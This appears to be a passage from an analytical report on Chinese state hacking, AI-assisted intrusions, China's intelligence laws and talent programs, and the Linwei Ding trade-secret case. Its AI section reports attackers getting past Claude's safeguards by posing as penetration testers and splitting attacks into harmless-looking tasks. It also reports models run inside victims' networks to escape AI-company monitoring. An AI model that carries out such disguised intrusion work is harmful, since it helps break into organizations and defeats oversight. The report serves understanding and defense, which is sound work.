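But much Chinese hacking is far less skilled. Careless mistakes are better evidence of this than the frequent use of known flaws, which saves zero-days for harder targets. QTFY wrote fixed domain names into its software, which let the FBI disrupt it by seizing those domains. Some logins to the group's management system came from internet addresses in Nanjing, where its employer is based. APT1's hackers made a similar mistake in Shanghai more than a decade earlier.

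The evidence for comparing Chinese hackers with "the best", usually the US National Security Agency and a few others, is also incomplete. Western security companies publish far more about Chinese operations than about American ones. The published Chinese cases are the ones someone caught, which probably makes Chinese hackers look more careless than they are.

A few Chinese teams are probably close to the best at hiding from their victims, but the average contractor is much worse. Even Volt Typhoon did not hide from everyone. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs had been able to watch Silent Train since November 2023 because Lumen carries a lot of internet traffic and could see connections that the victims could not. A company relying only on its own logs would have found the activity much harder to detect.

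## AI as a tool of Chinese state hackers

Skilled hackers are scarce in China. The contractor i-Soon had trouble hiring qualified people, and a few researchers find many of the best software flaws. If AI can do part of the hackers' work, China's intelligence agencies could attack more targets without finding more talent. Most of the evidence that AI is already doing some of this work comes from American technology companies and security firms, which can see some of the hackers' activity but also sell AI or security products.

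Chinese groups use AI in three ways:

| Use | What the AI does | What it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Writes code and emails, translates, answers technical questions | Specialists' time |
| Agent | Carries out steps of a break-in with little supervision | Operators' hours |
| Model inside a hacked network | Works on the victim's own computers | Computing power, and the risk that an AI company notices |

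State hackers' oldest use of AI is to fix code and research vulnerabilities. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that state-linked groups from China and other countries were already asking models such as Google's Gemini for this help in early 2025. They mostly failed to get around the models' safeguards or gain new abilities.

Such help has since become routine. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a Chinese group, Basin Castle, that uses language models to profile valuable targets, translate phishing emails, write malware and fix commands that fail inside a hacked network. Another group, APT24, uses Gemini throughout its attacks and also to write political propaganda. A group with this help can do without translators and some programmers, but a person still has to run each break-in.

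An agent can take over much of that work. It uses a model to choose an action, carries it out with other software, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Hackers have long automated their work with scripts, but a script follows fixed steps and tends to fail when a network differs from what its author expected.

### The campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

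A human operator chose each target. The hackers' own software then split the job into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses. Most of the tasks also looked harmless on their own.

Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It also kept detailed notes, so one operator could easily take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

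The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what data to copy out. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

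Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Their other tools were mostly open-source programs for testing networks, which they coordinated with new software.

The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, code or network records that others could use to investigate. It also asked why Chinese hackers who wanted to stay hidden would use an American company's product when they had plenty of Chinese models. Anthropic had weakened its credibility by first claiming that the AI made thousands of requests per second, which it corrected a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

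The complaint about evidence is fair, since outsiders have no way to check who was giving the orders. But Anthropic could see what Claude was doing, so its description of the attacks is probably reliable. The hackers may have chosen Claude over Chinese models simply because they found it better at the job, and their cover story worked long enough for several break-ins.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports finding it among every type of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, and concludes that a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign of a state. CyberScoop reports that one group of Chinese speakers had Claude researching vulnerabilities around the clock. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at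 a university in Hunan and that the group found several zero-days in a major security product.

### UNC6508 and the victim's own computers

UNC6508, a little-known group that Google links to China, spent more than a year secretly stealing data from American and Canadian research institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). It looked for information on subjects including military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The group repeatedly attacked REDCap, software that manages medical and scientific research data. In one case it installed malware that collected passwords and survived upgrades. It later got into an administrator's account and set up rules that forwarded selected emails.

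In September 2026 Google said it suspected the same group of installing an open-weight AI model, one that anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had already breached. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this gave the hackers free computing power. It also hid their instructions to the model from any AI company that might have been monitoring them. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. When the model runs in the victim's cloud, only the victim and its cloud provider could detect the activity.

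Victims might notice a higher computing bill. Large models need expensive chips, and a sudden rise in chip use is suspicious. Ticong points out that research institutions already use a lot of computing, which makes the extra work easier to miss. An AI developer uses far more, but it also has good reason to know what each of its chips is doing.

UNC6508 also targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. That is better evidence of Chinese interest in AI secrets than anything in the i-Soon files, although these institutions are probably easier to break into than a leading AI company.

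### Artex

A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for cyber defense, and hackers adapted it for attacks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Artex uses AI agents to automate break-ins, typically by trying many exploits for known flaws that the target has not fixed. Artex has no model of its own, so its users must connect it to one. The engineer removed the public code in October, but the FBI says copies and modified versions still circulate.

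On 4 December The New York Times reported that Chinese-linked hackers had most likely used Artex to break into three American government systems. One was an intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. The others were the FBI's National Crime Information Center and a system at the Agriculture Department. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) summarizes that report and the earlier public statements about Artex:

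| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said | Whom they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | CrowdStrike | Hackers used Artex against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor firms | A group connected to China |
| 13 November | FBI | Hackers used it against government, finance, technology and defense organizations | "Malicious actors" |
| 25 November | Microsoft | State-sponsored and criminal groups use it | Several groups, including Salt Typhoon |
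| 30 November | CISA | The agency responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, some at federal civilian agencies | Nobody |
| 4 December | US officials, via the Times | Hackers breached the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems | Most likely hackers linked to China |

The public record therefore establishes that hackers have used tools like Artex against federal agencies. China is still only suspected of these three breaches, though officials told the Times they had become "more confident" that it was responsible. None of the affected agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible by that evening, and it was unclear how serious the breaches were. Reuters could not verify the Times report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The article's headline called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but IANS describes the CIA system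 as unclassified. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, accused unnamed parties of using cybersecurity issues to "smear China".

The engineer's nationality is weak evidence about the attackers, because anyone could download the code. Investigators need other evidence, such as the server the hackers appear to have rented. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, shared its research on that server with the Times.

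The breaches are also weak evidence of how well Artex would do against a well-guarded network, because even an important government database can run on outdated software.

### How many operators AI could replace

Suppose a break-in used to take an operator 100 hours. If AI does 80–90% of the work, the operator has 10–20 hours left and could run five to ten times as many break-ins. If checking the AI's work for mistakes takes another ten hours, each break-in takes the operator 20–30 hours, and they could run about three to five times as many.

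Even this estimate may be too high. An agent may run hundreds of tests that a person would never have bothered with, so AI's share of the work can be larger than the share of human time it saves.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, on state-linked Chinese groups. The groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware development. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of AI's effect, but the volume includes failed attempts, and the groups may also have added staff or received new orders at the same time.

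Lee also describes a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwan's government, which the Israeli security firm Dream called nearly autonomous. Hackers with suspected links to China ran up to eight AI agents over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion involving AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

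Agents probably save less time in finding targets, because ordinary software already does much of that work. QTFY was scanning the internet on a large scale years before AI agents could. The bigger savings come after entry, when an intruder has to understand an unfamiliar network. An agency could then explore the network of a minor supplier that previously didn't justify a week of an operator's time. The number of hackers China employs is becoming a less useful measure of what they can do.

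Microsoft says Artex can go from first reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes", depending on how the hackers set it up and how well the target defends itself. At that speed, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent the break-in.

### What still limits an automated attack

An AI agent still needs a way into a network, so a tool like Artex has few exploits to try against a company that has fixed known flaws and protects its logins. The 2025 campaign failed against most of its targets even with a capable model. An agency could give its AI agents a zero-day, but a noisy automated attack could easily expose it, because the defender may record the exploit and report it to the software's maker.

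Judgment is harder to automate than scanning. A human operator who knows what Beijing wants can recognize a valuable file that looks dull, or leave alone a machine that seems to be a trap. Acting on an AI's false result, such as a password that does not work, may only waste time in a poorly monitored network but can set off an alarm in a closely monitored one.

Fast attacks are also easier to detect. Joe Lin, head of the American offensive cyber firm Twenty, said of this speed, "You're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth." An agent that sends several requests a second does not look like an administrator at work, so it loses much of the benefit of living off the land. The hackers behind Silent Train, however, put stealth first.

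But hackers can tell an agent to work slowly. A slow intrusion used to require a skilled person to keep returning to the same network for months, whereas an agent can wait with almost no human effort. AI can also help malware escape detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. Chinese groups could do the same, so the need for stealth may not limit automated attacks for long.

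### Whether defenders gain as much

AI can help defenders with work that has long overwhelmed them. A company whose software raises ten false alarms a day could have a model investigate every one. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the 2025 campaign. Defenders also already know their own networks, which an intruder has to learn.

Fixing a software flaw often takes longer than finding it, because a company has to test an update before installing it on a machine that customers depend on. A hacker can try an exploit and move on if it fails, and doesn't need a purchasing department's permission to adopt a new tool. Dakota Cary told the Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it".

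It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Martin reported in September 2026 that vulnerability reports had reached record levels without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. CISA's alert about Artex came almost eleven weeks later, so his finding may already be out of date. Defenders with enough staff to act on the vulnerabilities AI finds probably gain at least as much as attackers do. An AI developer should have enough staff, but many of its small suppliers do not.

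### Dependence on American models

Some hackers who seemed to have their own AI were using commercial models. Tom's Hardware describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom hacking AI but which ran on models such as Gemini. American companies have some power over hackers who depend on their models, because they can monitor and ban accounts.

Chinese state hackers can increasingly avoid the controls on Western AI models by using Chinese ones. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", and nobody can ban users from a model they have already downloaded. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of them, so outsiders learn less about attacks that use these models. Artex makes switching easier because it works with outside models. For routine intrusions, losing access to Claude or Gemini would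 now be little more than a nuisance to a Chinese agency.

The strongest American models may still give hackers an advantage against the hardest targets. Even 360's founder has said that Chinese AI lags behind American models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, and that the cases it caught involved weaker models. That may be because its safeguards worked or because it missed some misuse.

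The head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, seems to take the American models seriously. In a September 2026 article in the journal of China's internet regulator, he cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that some countries could now find vulnerabilities quickly, link them into attacks automatically, and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, Martin notes, and he did not mention China's own hacking.

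The article was also a political document. Chen's first warning was that AI threatens "political security", and he criticized American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". The article is good evidence of what the MSS wants Chinese officials to worry about, but weak evidence of what its hackers use. Still, a service that fears a rival having these abilities has an obvious reason to want them itself. It could wait for Chinese developers to catch up, train a model on American models' outputs, or try to steal those models' weights.

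## Legal compulsion and talent programs

A Chinese agency can try to get an American company's technology without breaking into its network, by pressuring or rewarding someone who already has access, such as an employee or a supplier with staff in China. Chinese law gives citizens and companies broad duties to help the intelligence services. The government also pays scientists and engineers abroad to bring their expertise to China, and most of that recruitment is legal.

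### What the laws require

Three laws matter most:

| Law | Main duty | Penalty for refusing | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support intelligence work and keep it secret (Article 7) | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for obstructing it (Article 28) | Agencies may work abroad (Article 10), but the law is silent on foreign subsidiaries |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Cooperate when the police or state security collect data for national security or criminal cases (Article 35) | Fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan, about $7,000–70,000 (Article 48) | Covers handling of data abroad that harms China's security (Article 2) |
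| Counter-Espionage Law (amended 2023) | Answer truthfully when state security investigates spying (Article 32) | For refusing to hand over data, the fines in the Data Security Law (Article 59) | Covers foreigners who spy on China or pay others to do it (Article 10) |

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, its best-known provision, requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help.

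The Data Security Law can require a Chinese company to help its own government investigate, but it also restricts the help the company can give foreign governments. Under Article 36, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval, and it can be fined up to 5 million yuan for a serious violation.

The 2023 changes to the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying, which had centered on state secrets and intelligence, to include any documents or data "related to national security and interests". The law does not define those interests. The broader wording makes it riskier for people in China to collect the kind of company records that outside researchers have used to identify state hacking contractors.

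The laws are clearest about data inside China. If an American firm rents servers in Shanghai from a Chinese cloud company, state security can order that company to hand over the data on them. It is much less clear whether state security could order the same company's American subsidiary to copy a customer's files in Virginia. The subsidiary would break American law by complying. But if engineers in China can log in to the Virginia servers, state security can order them to copy the files instead, because they are clearly under Chinese jurisdiction.

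### The dispute over the intelligence law

Many Western officials read Article 7 as a general power to make any Chinese company or citizen spy. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on China's security services, made an early version of this argument in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He thought the law moved China's security legislation from defense toward offense, because it obliges people to help with intelligence work in general, not only with catching spies.

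Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, had an obvious interest in reading the law more narrowly. It gave American regulators a legal opinion from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law does not let the government force companies to plant spying tools in their equipment.

Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, has no such interest, but he also thinks foreigners make too much of Article 7. The text gives him some support. Article 7 is a general statement of duty, which is common in Chinese legislation, and it sets out no procedure for issuing orders. The verb in Article 14 can mean either "request" or "require". Article 28 punishes obstruction, but refusing to steal a file is arguably not obstruction. Article 8 also requires the agencies to respect people's rights.

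These points would be more persuasive if a company could rely on them in court. Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, made this objection to Huawei's legal opinion in 2019. A phrase like "in accordance with law" protects a company only if an independent body can rule that the MSS has broken the law, and Chinese courts answer to the Party. The duty of secrecy makes a challenge even less likely, because a company that publicly complained about an order might be committing a second offense.

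Daum is probably right about what the text means, but Clarke is probably right that this does little to help a company under pressure. Daum's 2024 article, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*, suggests that he accepts much of Clarke's point. No public case shows an agency using Article 7 to make someone steal foreign technology, perhaps because such cases are kept secret or because agencies rarely need to cite Article 7.

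### The Party's informal power

Chinese officials can put a lot of pressure on a company without citing a law. They approve licenses, loans, land and share sales, and they can start a tax or data investigation. The Party also has branches inside most large companies. Executives know that officials can detain them or stop them from leaving the country.

The e-commerce company Alibaba and its financial affiliate, Ant Group, for example, could refuse to share data with the state for a while, but not once the leadership cared enough. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and another technology giant, Tencent, had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's huge share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Less than a year later, Ant's consumer loan service began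 sharing data with the central bank.

Officials also use this power on people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might give away secrets.

Informal power therefore matters more than the statute when an agency wants help from a company in China, but it is weaker over people abroad. An engineer in California may still have parents or property in China, and Chinese police have threatened the families of dissidents who live abroad, but there is far less public evidence of agencies using such threats to obtain technology. A frightened engineer could report the threat to the FBI or hand over useless files, so an agency has good reason to prefer people who want the money or the job.

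### How talent programs work

A talent program pays people with valuable expertise to work in China or for a Chinese institution. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, defines the programs as a way to get people doing research abroad to "transmit that knowledge and research" to China in exchange for salaries, laboratories and other rewards. The prosecutors' definition omits the more ordinary purpose of bringing students home. For decades many of China's best students had gone abroad and stayed, and the government wanted some of them to return.

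The best-known program is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Party's personnel department started in 2008. By 2017 it had recruited more than 7,000 people, according to a 2019 report by a US Senate subcommittee. *Hunting the Phoenix*, a 2020 study by Alex Joske for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counted more than 200 talent programs, over 80% of them run by provinces, cities or other bodies below the national level. It also found 600 overseas recruitment stations, often run by associations of Chinese professionals, which are paid to find candidates.

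A candidate usually needs a Chinese university or company as a host. The host helps with the application, which the program's reviewers judge. Successful candidates sign a contract with the host, and funding may come from the host, the local government and the central government. Some recruits move to China, while others keep their jobs abroad and visit for a few months a year.

Talent program contracts can be generous. Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, up to $50,000 a month, plus about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to publish and apply for patents in the university's name, train its young researchers and organize conferences.

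Most recruits are less famous. A 2023 study in Science found that recruits to the plan's version for young scientists were very good, but those who turned the offer down were better on average. After moving, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. This gives China a large benefit without any theft.

The Thousand Talents Plan disappeared from public view in 2018, when American investigators began looking into it. Universities removed lists of recruits from their websites, and officials told host institutions to stop using the name. Recruiting continued under other names. In 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a program run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was offering signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help buying a home. It recruited in sensitive fields such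 as semiconductors and did not publish the names of the people it chose.

The secrecy may have been meant as much to protect recruits from American investigators as to hide wrongdoing. It still made the problem worse, because employers can no longer look up who has signed a contract, and recruits who keep quiet look guilty.

### Which conduct is legal

In the United States, it is generally legal to apply to a Chinese talent program, join one or move to China for a better job. But recruits can commit crimes in connection with their contracts. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal investigators about his participation and of failing to report income and a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving China anything secret.

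The rules are stricter for people with US government research money. Under a 2022 law, applicants for federal grants must certify that they are not in a "malign" talent program, for example one from China that requires recruits to hide the contract or transfer intellectual property without permission. An engineer at a private AI company without federal grants makes no such promise to the government. The engineer's employment contract may forbid outside work, but enforcing it is normally up to the employer.

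Taking an employer's trade secrets is a crime whether or not a talent program is involved. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programs between 2014 and 2022, and those applications suggest a motive for his crime. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, having copied files from a company that developed sensors for detecting missile launches. *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* (Tseng, 2026) gives his sentence as 46 months.

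### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The Ding case is the best-documented theft from a leading AI company by someone with ties to China. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers that train its AI models. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, covering Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems for running other companies' chips, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take model weights.

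He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say this detour helped him avoid immediate detection. He began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports a total of more than 14,000 pages, of which the government said 2,425 contained trade secrets.

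Ding had been looking for work in China well before that. A recruiter named Julian Li started talking to him in August 2020 and introduced him to six companies without success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing AI chips. Li then put him in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. They spoke in May 2022, the month the uploads began. In June Yuan offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

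In August, Yuan asked Ding whether the contents of Moma, Google's internal website, were confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after someone left the job. He was right that engineers can take general skills to a new employer, but he already had hundreds of the documents.

Rongshu's plan to build an AI supercomputer failed to attract investors. Ding left in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, which joined MiraclePlus, a startup program in Beijing. Prosecutors said he got in partly by deception, submitting a video demonstration of Google's technology as his own. He also listed as a reference a Google vice president who had never met him, with an email address that prosecutors say Ding had set up himself. Someone using that account agreed to a phone call with MiraclePlus, but it is unclear whether the call took place. In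 November 2023, Ding told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computer on this scale.

Google noticed some new uploads in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. A colleague was scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. Ding told an investigator over a video call that he had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later Google learned about the presentation in Beijing, checked Ding's earlier activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

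At the trial, his lawyers called the files personal notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they also argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that patents had already made some of the information public. The government's experts replied that the files would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. China may therefore have gained almost nothing from the theft.

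### The verdict and the partial acquittal

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took three hours to reach its verdict. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

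On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

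Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department notes that MiraclePlus bought a stake in Zhisuan. Unless the department has unpublished evidence, this is a weak case against MiraclePlus, which Ding had allegedly deceived. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response and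 said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Whether the state directed Ding

Ding's espionage convictions were overturned because prosecutors did not prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. They did not have to prove that he was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives the lack of such proof as the reason for the ruling. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Chhabria had decided in 2025 that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to sponsor the theft or receive the secrets.

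The main problem was that Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in government customers came from autumn 2023. Chhabria said at a June hearing that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was seeking those customers, but Chhabria thought that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. If they had, they might have kept the espionage convictions.

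Ding had contacts with the Chinese state. He said Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had offered to help invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. He met officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing, signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan, and listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer. In December 2023 he applied to a talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the program accepted him.

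Ding's conduct looks like that of a founder trying to raise money in a country where the state is a major investor and customer. In the acquittal order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Judge Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He thought the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A professional intelligence service would probably not want to run an operation that way.

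The government could have secret intelligence it chose not to use in court. But the FBI had searched Ding's devices, and prosecutors had his messages with Yuan and his employees, so an officer giving him orders would probably have left some trace. When the MSS's Jiangsu department went after jet engine technology, the FBI found a detailed record of the operation in an officer's phone backup.

The case is therefore better evidence about the incentives Beijing creates than about China's intelligence services. Subsidies, talent programs and state customers make it profitable to bring American AI expertise to China, and some people will also bring their employers' documents. The state can benefit without choosing the target or taking any risk, but it has little control over the results. Ding chose what to copy on his own, several investors turned him down, and the FBI caught him before he had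 built anything.

It is hard to prove in court that trade secret theft was meant to benefit a state, even when the state owns the company involved. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to companies controlled by the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker. But American prosecutors never managed to try Pangang. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes years of argument over whether prosecutors had delivered the summons properly. They dropped the case in July 2026.

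### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and soon also began charging university researchers with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, often on grant forms. Many of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. The department dropped its charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost his job and spent almost five years fighting his case before an appeals court overturned his last conviction in July 2024.

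MIT Technology Review examined the initiative's cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. The low conviction rate makes the initiative look somewhat worse than it was, because many defendants were in China and American courts could not try them. But the government also did badly in the academic cases, which are a fairer test because most of those defendants were in the United States.

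The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. That perception has persisted, and Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off his jury. Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

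The prosecutions also harmed researchers who were never charged. In a survey of about 1,300 American faculty members of Chinese descent, published in 2023 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Still, any researcher who moves to China because they feel under suspicion is doing what the talent programs pay people to do. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

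AI companies have more to lose from China's legal compulsion and talent programs than most employers. MacroPolo, a research group, used papers from a leading AI conference to track researchers and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still there.

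Suppose a company employs 500 people from China and one of them is stealing from it. Keeping all 500 away from its most important work would stop the thief, but the company would lose the help of 499 honest people there and do nothing about thieves from anywhere else. Ding's conduct was a much better warning sign than his nationality. He uploaded confidential files month after month, had a second job and got a colleague to scan his badge. When Google finally checked his full upload history in December 2023, it found the theft within days.

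## How large the apparatus is

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people hack for it. Western officials have given very large numbers, but these cover different groups of people, and several come from agencies or committees that wanted more spending on the threat. A rough count based on what is known about the MSS's departments and contractors gives a smaller number, perhaps several thousand on the civilian side. Probably far fewer could break into a very well-defended network.

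### The published figures

In April 2023, then-FBI director Christopher Wray told a House subcommittee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all those staff worked only on China. Warminsky, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, reports that the FBI was asking for 192 more cyber positions and $63.4 million. Wray (2024) repeated the ratio a year later in *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2025* and told the subcommittee that its decisions would determine what the FBI could spend against the Chinese threat. Lin (2026) also quoted the ratio in testimony.

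Wray did not say whom he counted as a hacker or how many cyber staff the FBI had. His 2024 budget request covered 13,623 agents and 3,337 intelligence analysts in all. If 5% to 10% of them worked on cyber cases, his 50-to-1 ratio would imply about 42,000 to 85,000 Chinese hackers. Counting support staff, who made up 153 of the 192 positions the FBI requested in 2023, would raise the estimate.

*China's Cyber Capabilities*, part of a 2022 report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says the PLA reportedly has as many as 60,000 cyber personnel, ten times as many as the American military's Cyber Mission Force. Its only source is Schneider (2022), *U.S. Military Strategy and Domestic Policy Coordination*, hearing testimony that was mainly about American forces. Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had no budget of her own at stake. But the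 commission was questioning whether American cyber forces had enough resources, and a large Chinese figure helped the argument that they did not.

The 60,000 are people who "could support" cyberwarfare, a group that may include analysts, technicians and instructors. But The Washington Times (2022) described them as troops "devoted to offensive cyberattacks". The American side of the comparison is narrow, because the Cyber Mission Force excludes the National Security Agency, which does much of America's hacking abroad.

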